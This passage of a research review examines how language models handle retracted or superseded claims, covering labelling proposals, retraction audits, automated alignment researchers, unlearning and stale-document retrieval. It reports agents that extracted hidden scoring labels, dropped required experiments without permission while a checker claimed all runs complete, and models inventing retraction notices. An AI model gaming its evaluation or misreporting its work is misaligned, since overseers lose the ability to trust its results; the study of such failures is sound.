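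Both experiments used artificial text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their result has yet to be reproduced on the kind of data that real language models train on. Such a test would have to show whether a model also learns how reliable a label such as "alignmentforum.org" is when the posts there range from careful proofs to guesses.

### Marking every document with its date and address

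In 2023, a group of alignment researchers proposed adding the date and web address to all pretraining text. They wanted to use language models to predict future alignment research. A model prompted for an Alignment Forum post from 2050 might imitate a fictional one written today, because its training data contains no real posts from 2050. If every training document had its true date and address, a prompt with a future date in the same format might lead the model to predict a real post instead. The group also suggested training on documents in chronological order.

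An informal test with GPT-3.5 gave the idea some support, at least for sources. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote a vague essay to the effect that there was no single solution. When the heading was preceded by "ARC Technical Report", naming an alignment research organisation, the model began a report that was presented as containing one. The group had also tried adding a future date, but removed that example because further checks left them unsure whether the date had any effect.

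They suggested putting the labels at random points in each document, with the date and address in random order. A developer could then give the model an unlabelled text followed by the opening marker of a label, and the model would fill in its estimate of the date and source. This would directly test whether an alignment assistant can tell a 2022 argument from a 2026 one.

The group worried most about mislabelling. If a model learns that some labels in its training data are wrong, it may rely less on any label in a prompt. The group recommended keeping training labels as accurate as possible and giving the model clear evidence of their accuracy. A developer could still use an invented label in a prompt, as long as no invented labels appeared in training.

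Alignment posts would be difficult to date accurately. Suppose an author publishes a post in 2022 and adds a correction at the top in 2024. Tagging the whole post 2022 would teach the model that people already knew about the mistake that year, while tagging it 2024 would teach the model that the original argument was new then. The original text and the correction need separate dates, which requires the post's edit history.

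### What each label could teach

| Label | What a model could learn from it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Date tag | What people claimed in each year | Direct tests on facts that change by year |
| Source tag | How useful text from that source tends to be | Tests with random tags, and faster pretraining with web addresses |
| "Withdrawn" | That later evidence contradicts text with this label | Related tests with warnings and with "is not" |

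Date tags are the best tested of the three, though they haven't been tested on refuted research. They should help most when opinion changed clearly over several years and the prompt includes the current date. They would help much less with a claim that people questioned immediately. For example, the original paper on contrast-consistent search and the first doubts about it would both be tagged 2022.

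A source tag applies to everything from one source, so it can't single out one bad claim in a paper. It could still help a model learn less from a site that is often wrong, if the training data includes enough reliable text to show that the site is unreliable.

Of the three labels, only "withdrawn" describes the document's own status, and these experiments tested it only indirectly. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warnings had little effect on plausible claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements on questions about who an alias referred to, but not on questions about details such as the person's country. The model must have learned the meaning of "is not" in pretraining, but the wording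 affected only some of its answers.

A model may therefore need to learn from examples that even a familiar label such as "withdrawn" marks unreliable claims. A developer could train it on many withdrawn papers together with the later work that contradicts them, then test whether it absorbs less from newly labelled papers. Alignment research probably has too few formal withdrawals for this, but a developer could add retracted papers from other sciences, which have thousands.

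## What current models say about retracted papers

Language models tested without web search usually fail to identify even famous retracted papers as retracted. Retracted papers are the closest thing to a natural test of how models handle superseded claims. The claim entered the training text when the paper was published, and a dated public notice later withdrew it, so researchers didn't have to generate documents or invent a warning.

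A retracted paper's findings may still be sound, because journals sometimes retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or breaches of ethics. Even when the data are unreliable, other studies may support the same finding.

Models often reject a conclusion that still holds after one reason for it is withdrawn. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, and so should still have been chosen, the models' accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When a different candidate should have been chosen, accuracy was 93.1%. Having the models write a short reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. A model that makes this mistake might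 conclude from the refutation of contrast-consistent search that the 2022 measurements were wrong too, although only the argument built on them failed.

A model can fail on a retracted paper by lacking information about the retraction, by having that information but not mentioning it, or by repeating the finding as fact. Naming a retracted paper isn't a failure in itself, so Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score that counts retracted work used as support without a warning, but not neutral historical mentions.

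### Not knowing about the retraction

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) is the most direct test of what models say about retracted papers. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, running offline, the title and abstract of each of 161 retracted articles and asked whether it had been retracted and why. Thelwall chose articles that had attracted unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, to give the models the best chance of having learned about the retractions. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs.

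OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 retracted articles as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19, so the models missed 82 to 88% of them. All three identified the same 14 articles. Independent guesses at those rates would have produced less than one such agreement, so the models had clearly learned about some of the retractions in training.

The information the models had learned was often vague. Their explanations for correct answers were usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma, for example, attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to fabricated data and results that others couldn't reproduce. The journal's notice instead cited an inaccurate account of the materials, measurements and data processing.

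The 82 to 88% may overstate how little information the models had retained about retractions, because the prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract. Many answers were that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction, so the models may not have drawn on anything else. A differently worded question might have elicited more information about retractions.

A failure to recall a retraction may also reflect a broader weakness in recalling basic facts about articles. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess which journal had published each one. It was right for 32.6% of the most cited articles and 2.7% of the uncited ones. A model that can't identify an article's journal from its abstract is unlikely to recall that the article was retracted.

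Models are much better at identifying retracted papers when the input includes the retraction notice. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models had the full text, they identified the retraction in eight of nine answers.

### False alarms

The comparison set contained 34,070 articles from eight journals. The models wrongly described an article as retracted 55 times when given the full text and 28 times when given only the title and abstract, in each case out of about 49,000 usable answers. Some of these errors included a detailed, invented retraction notice.

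Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study by Konradin Metze and colleagues in which false alarms were much more common. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, which included 50 retracted papers by the anaesthesia researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly marked as retracted almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

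The difference probably arose because Metze's list named the author, while Thelwall's prompts did not. Boldt has more retractions than almost anyone, and the chatbots seem to have extended that reputation to unretracted papers. An alignment assistant could make the same mistake about a researcher or research programme with one well-known failure.

In this test, models couldn't make up for missing knowledge by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether articles contained clear errors of method, they reported such errors in most of the articles from every journal, and Gemma reported them in nearly all, so the models would have flagged both sound and unsound work.

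### Knowing but not mentioning it

People who ask a model about a subject or a paper seldom ask whether a journal has retracted the paper. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, had GPT-4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction. For 73% of the articles, the average score was between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

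This test can't distinguish a model that doesn't know about a retraction from one that knows but doesn't mention it. But the model could use a retraction notice when given one. For two further articles, the researchers had accidentally submitted the notice in place of the abstract, and those articles got average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the lowest possible score of 1.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues took the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells, asked three chatbots which study had reached each one, and counted how often the chatbots gave a warning. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and gave a warning in 46 or 47 of those cases (the paper gives both figures). Grok 3 used a retracted paper 69 times and gave a warning 32 times. DeepSeek-v3 used only one, without a warning, but its low count is not evidence of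 caution because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

A chatbot that omits a warning may have no information about the retraction. Checking this requires asking about the same paper in more than one way. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) used five requests to test nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. The first two requests asked for an overview of the subject and for relevant articles, the third asked for a summary of the paper, and the last two asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. The table gives the results for the 15 papers, with the three tools built for research at the bottom.

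| Tool (mid-2025 version) | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers used in overviews or article lists without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may have done badly because several rely on fixed databases that don't regularly take in new retractions. The second column also makes the tools look better than they are, because a tool that failed to find the paper couldn't be marked wrong for omitting a warning. Paying for a tool doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, MSK Library reports inconsistent results from SciSpace, Consensus and Elicit, all paid products.

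Better retraction data may help a good deal. *MIT Technology Review* tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, in an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database and beSpacific. Elicit used 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data and cited only 5 in an August 2025 retest, according to the article. The July version of Consensus that Labenbacher and colleagues tested may not have had the new data.

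In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested search tools on one famous retracted paper and found that Scopus AI omitted it from its results without any notice. This keeps the bad finding out of a summary, but it doesn't warn someone who has already read the paper that it was retracted.

None of these audits covers the leading models of late 2026. The most recent evidence is one illustrative example in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026). When asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Of that study's 94 citations, 75 came before the retraction, so most of the papers that cite it could not have mentioned the retraction.

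### Repeating the finding as fact

To test whether a model accepts a retracted finding, researchers have to ask about the finding without mentioning the paper. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. They excluded articles retracted only for duplication or ethical violations.

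About two-thirds of the answers were positive, including those that called a claim partly true or consistent with research. Only 1.1% called a claim false, though another 22% described it as unestablished or unsupported. The model endorsed 12 of the claims all ten times. Some retracted claims may be true, so a positive answer was not necessarily a mistake. But the model also affirmed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah that was based on a single forged fossil, from an article the journal had retracted in 2012. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests ways of removing such claims and gives an example of a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, still asserting an invalidated one.

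GPT-4o-mini also cast doubt on five of the claims in all ten answers. Three were about COVID-19, one about hearing aids and dementia, and one about proteins on white blood cells. Yet it had never mentioned a retraction when reporting on the articles these claims came from, so it may have cast doubt on the findings without recalling that the papers had been retracted.

The 82 to 88% from Thelwall's 2026 test therefore does not measure how often models treat retracted findings as true. A model trained on later research may correctly report that a treatment doesn't work, yet fail to identify an early paper supporting it as retracted. For an alignment assistant, treating the retracted finding as true is the more serious failure, because a research plan depends on what is true and seldom on whether a particular paper was retracted.

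### Would alignment claims do better or worse?

Models probably do worse with superseded alignment claims than with retracted papers. Publishers often label a retracted paper in its title, and databases list it, so a developer can connect a search tool to the list, as Consensus did. Forum posts with failed arguments are seldom labeled, and no database lists them. If models fail to identify most retractions that journals announced and newspapers reported, they seem unlikely to identify claims that an author quietly dropped.

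However, a retraction notice may contain little about the science, while a refutation in alignment research usually explains what is wrong. People who read the original claim also tend to read the same few forums, where they discuss the objections at length. Corrections could therefore make up a much larger share of the writing about a disputed alignment claim than retraction notices do of the writing about a medical paper. Most of the attention that put Thelwall's 161 articles on the list may have gone to the original findings.

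The retraction studies give this argument some support. Three of the five claims that GPT-4o-mini consistently doubted were about COVID-19, a subject of intense public debate, although OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful about public health. Ai2 ScholarQA warned about the famous paper in Tay's test, but used 17 of the 21 papers on medical imaging without a warning. Tay wondered whether the famous paper had made the test too easy, since critics had already examined its flaws on several sites and in journals.

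Models will probably handle well-known disputes, such as the one over contrast-consistent search, better than the retraction figures suggest, and obscure forum posts worse. The advantage may be smaller than the COVID-19 cases suggest, because even famous alignment disputes get far less public discussion than COVID-19 treatments did. To check, researchers could compare superseded claims that were disputed publicly for a long time with claims that a single comment refuted. They could ask models separately whether anyone had refuted the post and whether the claim was true.

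## Would automated researchers repeat an outdated consensus?

The argument that automated researchers would repeat an outdated consensus assumes that a model has absorbed that consensus in training, that its research task doesn't expose the error, and that whoever reviews its work holds the same view. If so, the view passes into new research, which later models train on. Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument, but several studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of it.

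Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, make a broader version of the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They warn that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments of whether a new system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper reports no experiment on outdated claims, though such claims are one likely source of the errors it describes.

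### Do agents rely on what they already know?

Research agents draw heavily on methods they remember. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

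Two newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and also searched the code it was working on for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried SDPO too but gave up on it after several failed experiments.

The newer models may be generally more capable, so knowing about SDPO might not explain the whole difference. SDPO also works, so the test can't show whether an agent would persist with a refuted method. Fable 5.1's behaviour suggests that a few bad results can outweigh a model's memory, even when that memory is correct.

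The agents' write-ups are more worrying than their scores. Astra's didn't mention SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis of its method. Sol's and Fable 5's barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agents' reasoning showed that they had used it. Without a citation to, say, a 2022 paper, an old idea can appear new, and a reviewer won't know to look for rebuttals.

Agents working on alignment problems also converge on well-known methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The study attributes this to "the dominant literature".

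A method may dominate the literature because it works. But the same study suggests how an outdated claim could spread among agents. Removing the agents' shared survey of earlier methods cut their progress on sycophancy from 29.4% of the possible improvement to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence that the agents depended more on the survey than on their own searches. If the survey presented a refuted claim as current, every agent would read that claim.

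### Does the task expose the error?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In others, such as deciding what a paper implies about the safety of a future system, human judgement may be systematically wrong.

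Alignment research has many such difficult tasks because its most important outcome is hard to observe. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful system just to see whether it causes serious harm. Instead, they use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge what the results imply.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgements by continuing to experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

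That argument is strongest for final decisions about very capable systems. Many superseded claims concern models that researchers can test safely and repeatedly. For example, the argument for contrast-consistent search (CCS) stood for a year before Farquhar and colleagues refuted it with some algebra and experiments on existing models.

Anthropic tested its automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model provides the training labels for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in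 five days. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure, and acknowledges in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that most alignment problems aren't as neat.

One of the agents' best methods, which scored 0.93, used CCS. It trained a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and gave more weight to training examples where the probe agreed with the weak teacher. It then adjusted the strong model to make its preferences between pairs of answers confident and consistent. Let p be the probability that the model prefers the first answer, and p′ the same probability after the two answers swap places. The method rewarded the average of

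(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

If a model always prefers the longer answer, then p is 1 and p′ is 0, or the reverse, and either way the reward is 1, the maximum. Farquhar and colleagues had found the same weakness in CCS.

The weakness mattered less here because the method also used the weak teacher's labels, and the team scored the results against correct labels that the agents weren't supposed to see. (Some agents found ways to extract them, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.) If the probe had picked up something irrelevant, the score would probably have dropped and the agent could have tried something else.

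Even so, the write-up describes the probe as finding "an unsupervised truth direction", more than two years after the paper that showed why a successful CCS probe doesn't establish this. It's unclear whether an agent or one of the human authors chose the phrase, and the description may be correct in this case. But the score measured only whether the whole method improved the strong model, so the experiment's success didn't test the outdated interpretation of the probe.

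### Do agents change their conclusions when the evidence changes?

An experiment that contradicts an old view helps only if the agent revises its conclusion. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents biological data and compared their answers before and after withdrawing or reversing the evidence for the official answer. With the evidence withdrawn, the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit, although they had noticed that the evidence was missing. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either. A biologist might reasonably trust established knowledge over one odd dataset, but would be expected to mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer didn't mention it.

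*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) includes a similar case from chemistry. An agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule as its final answer anyway.

An automated researcher may be less likely to abandon an outdated claim if it starts out confident in it. The agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) recorded how likely it thought each hypothesis was before and after testing. Evidence reversed some of its beliefs, but never one that it had initially rated above 70% likely. This may only mean that the hypotheses it was confident about were true. The same pattern would be more troubling for a superseded claim, because years of supportive papers could make a model confident about something false.

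Researchers have begun to separate these explanations by inventing universes in which the evidence either fits or conflicts with a familiar scientific idea. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) suggests that strong prior knowledge speeds up an agent's search when it is correct but can draw the agent towards the wrong answer when it isn't. The team hasn't yet run a comparison without familiar ideas or repeated the work with other models, so it treats the role of pretraining as a hypothesis. This hypothesis fits the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which most implanted beliefs survived direct challenges.

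Bowkis and colleagues propose testing research agents on problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, because the answers are known but the model can't have memorized them. If some of those solutions overturned an earlier consensus, the same test would show whether agents can reject an outdated view.

### Do the reviewers share the view?

Review can catch an error that an experiment missed, unless the reviewers make the same error. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more shared errors than human research, because copies of a model share weights, training data and training rewards. Human reviewers also share biases, and papers rely on the same assumptions. In one of their examples, ten papers each give evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten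 could be wrong.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that nine reviewers each have a 0.3 probability of accepting a stale claim, and that they err independently. The probability that at least five accept it is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of nine. This comes to about 10%. If all nine err together, the probability is 30%, the same as for a single reviewer. With 25 independent reviewers, it falls below 2%, but with 25 who err together it is still 30%.

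Having independent reviewers improves a majority vote only if most of them are likely to reject the claim. The next table adds a case where the outdated view is still the consensus, so each reviewer has a 0.7 probability of accepting it.

| Each reviewer's probability of accepting | Majority accepts, independent errors | All nine accept, independent errors | Majority or all nine accept, fully shared errors |
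|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.002% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 4% | 70% |

When the consensus is outdated, nine independent reviewers who vote do worse than one reviewer. Requiring the author to answer every objection would work better, since at least one of the nine would object 96% of the time. But this only works if the reviewers have different blind spots.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between the two extremes. Copies of one model can disagree because their answers vary from run to run and their instructions may differ. Models from different companies are less independent than they look. In Thelwall's test, for example, models from three companies tended to recognise the same retracted articles. Human alignment researchers aren't fully independent either, since many of them read the same few forums. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether AI reviewers are less independent than human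 ones.

Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid the mistakes its reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. If the reviewers believe an outdated claim, this training could reward a model for repeating it.

In one recent study, though, the AI reviewers found serious problems, and the agents failed to act on them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that weren't yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to the open web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

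The two agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but rejected them after small, weak experiments. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped with the human experts'. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

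Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents got stuck in an early view, while others attribute it to a lack of creativity or poor reasoning. The study didn't examine whether any of the agents' ideas came from outdated papers. The reviewers also had an easier job than they would with a superseded claim, because a reader can spot a hand-picked dataset in the paper itself but has to know about work the paper doesn't mention to spot an outdated premise.

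### Reasons for optimism

An agent can supplement what it learned in training by searching for new papers before every experiment, as the agents that worked on sycophancy did, and it can read far more of them than a person can. A human researcher who last followed a debate in 2023 may well be more out of date than an agent that has just searched for the latest work. However, newly retrieved text may not change a model's answer.

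Agents also abandon ideas that perform badly. On jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and on concealing uncertainty, the automated researchers switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization once it scored better. In one run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the main claim of the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent such results. If an outdated claim implies a prediction that an agent can easily test, these habits should often be enough to expose the claim.

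A developer can also tell an agent to look for rebuttals. For CCS this would be easy, since a search for papers citing the 2022 method would find the 2023 challenge. The automated alignment researchers already had to write a short paper with at least five references before they trained anything. Requiring them to search for replies to each reference would add little work.

However, an agent might stop following the instruction during a long project. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged rules about exploration time and later ignored them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open research problems, found that they sometimes replaced required work with easier work without permission. In one case, an agent's own checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. It would therefore be safer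 to give the search for rebuttals to a separate agent and have someone check its results.

Even a diligent search covers only the claims that the agent recognises as claims. An agent that cites the CCS paper can search for replies to it, but it may never look up the idea that coherent answers reveal knowledge if it has absorbed that idea as background.

### Where an old view is most likely to survive

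An outdated view can affect which question a researcher chooses, how they design a test and how they interpret the result.

If an agent relies on an outdated claim when choosing what to study, some work might never happen. An agent that accepted the original CCS argument might think the problem of finding a model's knowledge without labels is mostly solved and work on something else. It would then not run the experiments that could contradict that belief. For now, people choose most of the questions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of that work, and they consider steering a body of research hard to supervise.

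Giving agents different starting points may help. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose freely, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own outputs. According to Anthropic, they still did almost three times as well as the human baseline, but much worse than agents that had each received a different, deliberately vague direction. The ten-failure study tried accepting only methods that another model judged novel. In behavioural audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Variety makes it less likely that every agent shares an outdated assumption, but an unusual idea can also be based on one.

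A test exposes an outdated method if the measure of success doesn't depend on the old claim. Wen and colleagues had such a measure because they scored predictions against correct labels. An agent that used a CCS probe to decide whether a new training method had made a model honest would lack one. It could spend days improving the probe's results without making the model more honest, and any later project that adopted the same measure would have the same problem. Researchers can check for this by trying the probe on questions with known answers and adding distracting words, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and "Shed".

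An old view is probably most likely to survive in the interpretation of results, because the experiment is over by then and nothing scores the explanation. A method can succeed for reasons unrelated to its published explanation, as the CCS probe in the weak-to-strong study may have done.

Agents can also create new unsupported claims. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues tried to build a detector for changes in a model's input data. When its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that one expert reviewer called "a huge leap". If an agent published that conclusion, later models could learn it from the literature as an established result.

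Some interpretations are easy to check. In the weak-to-strong study, someone could replace the CCS probe with one that tracks an irrelevant property, such as which answer is longer, and keep the rest of the method the same. If the score stayed near 0.93, the supposed truth direction would have contributed little to the method's success.

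## Removing a claim from a model, or checking it at answer time

If a trained model repeats a superseded claim, developers can try to remove the claim from its weights or have the model search documents before it answers. Neither method requires retraining the model from scratch. So far, attempts at removal have mostly changed the model's answers to particular questions without deleting the underlying claim. Searching documents works better, but if the search returns only the outdated document, the model can give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

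### How unlearning works

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. Developers collect questions whose answers the model should forget, and others that it should still answer. Write p(a | q) for the probability that the model gives to answer a when asked question q. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

E_forget[log p(a | q)] + λ × E_retain[−log p(a | q)]

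Each E is an average over one of the two sets of questions. The forget term falls as the unwanted answers become less likely, and the retain term falls as the answers worth keeping become more likely. The number λ sets how much weight retaining gets relative to forgetting.

Gradient difference is the method that follows this formula directly. Its weakness is that log p has no lower limit, so the forget term can continue to change the weights long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the forget term with the average of

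(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the same answer and β is a constant. This levels off at zero once the answer has become much less likely than it was.

Both formulas refer only to answers to particular questions. Developers have to hope that the claim behind the answers disappears along with them.

### What happened to claims from retracted papers

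In August 2026, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* introduced a benchmark, SciUnlearn, to test this. The team took papers from Dolma, a text collection used to train the open OLMo models, and had GPT-5 extract their main claims. The benchmark covers 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine, and 141 from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024.

For each claim, the team generated eight questions, including multiple-choice and true-or-false ones, and divided them into two sets with different wording. They trained a model to forget the answers to one set, then tested it on both. The following results are for OLMo-3-7B on the retracted papers, after it was trained to forget Set 1 using gradient difference.

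| Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1, which the model trained to forget | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| Set 2, on the same claims in other words | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Claims to keep, from related papers | 87.3% | 86.3% |

If the training had deleted the claims, the model would have had to guess on Set 2 and would probably have got fewer than half the answers right. It still got 78.5% right, so the claims must have remained in the weights, and the training had mainly suppressed the answers to the wording in Set 1. The result for computer science was even clearer, with accuracy falling from 94.2% to 58.2% on Set 1 but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on Set 2.

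In one partial exception, training OLMo to forget Set 2 of the retracted claims also lowered its score on Set 1, to 54.9%. But its score on the related claims it was supposed to keep fell too, from 87.3% to 68.3%, so some of the apparent forgetting was probably damage to related knowledge.

Llama-3-8B did forget both sets after NPO with a retain term on Set 1. Its scores on the retracted claims fell from 84.6% to 33.1% on Set 1 and from 76.2% to 12.8% on Set 2. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 51.1%, a large loss for removing 141 claims.

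The 12.8% is also suspiciously low, because a model that didn't know the answers would score higher by guessing. Llama was either failing to give usable answers or consistently avoiding the correct ones, which it could do only if it still had the information. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, warn that a model can stop giving a target answer because it refuses, returns empty text or repeats itself in loops, none of which is forgetting.

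Unlearning can also make a model assert the opposite of the claim. In two examples from SciUnlearn, the correct answer was "True" and all five unlearning methods made OLMo answer "False". Unlearning a refuted claim could therefore introduce a new mistake, such as denying the accuracy measurements for contrast-consistent search (CCS), which still stand.

Other unlearning research has found similar problems. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had supposedly forgotten the names of invented authors. It reports that the models produced the name about 90% of the time when given the answer up to that point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reworded the questions in a standard benchmark and found that the benchmark had considerably overestimated unlearning.

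SciUnlearn tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its set of retracted papers is small. It also didn't test methods that target the model's internal representation of a claim, which might work better. The paper is inconsistent about whether the runs on retracted papers updated all the weights or only a small added set, which could affect how deeply the models forgot the claims.

### When a search returns only the outdated document

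Retrieval leaves the claim in the weights and relies on the documents in the prompt to correct it. This can fail when the documents are out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine. It took the questions a model answered correctly on its own, then added a short document recommending the old answer.

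On the medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. A developer might well give a literature assistant this instruction to keep its answers tied to sources.

Larger and newer models did no better on medical questions. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 91% of its correct answers. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers, probably also with the instruction. The rate was lower on software questions, at 17 to 35% across four open models.

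Models followed a good document just as readily. When given the current recommendation and told to follow it, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including nearly all those they had previously got wrong. Retrieval can therefore correct an outdated model effectively if it supplies the right document.

In other experiments, models more often kept the answers they had learned in training. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models did so 47% of the time when a passage had one name swapped for another, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed fluent, coherent counter-evidence 96% of the time. The quality of the text seems to explain the difference. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models rely more on what they learned in training when the conflicting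 text is less plausible.

A superseded alignment paper is usually fluent, detailed and well argued, so a model is likely to follow it. The documents that Ahmed and colleagues used gave a recommendation without any argument or data. A full research paper could be more persuasive, though its caveats might make a careful model less likely to follow it.
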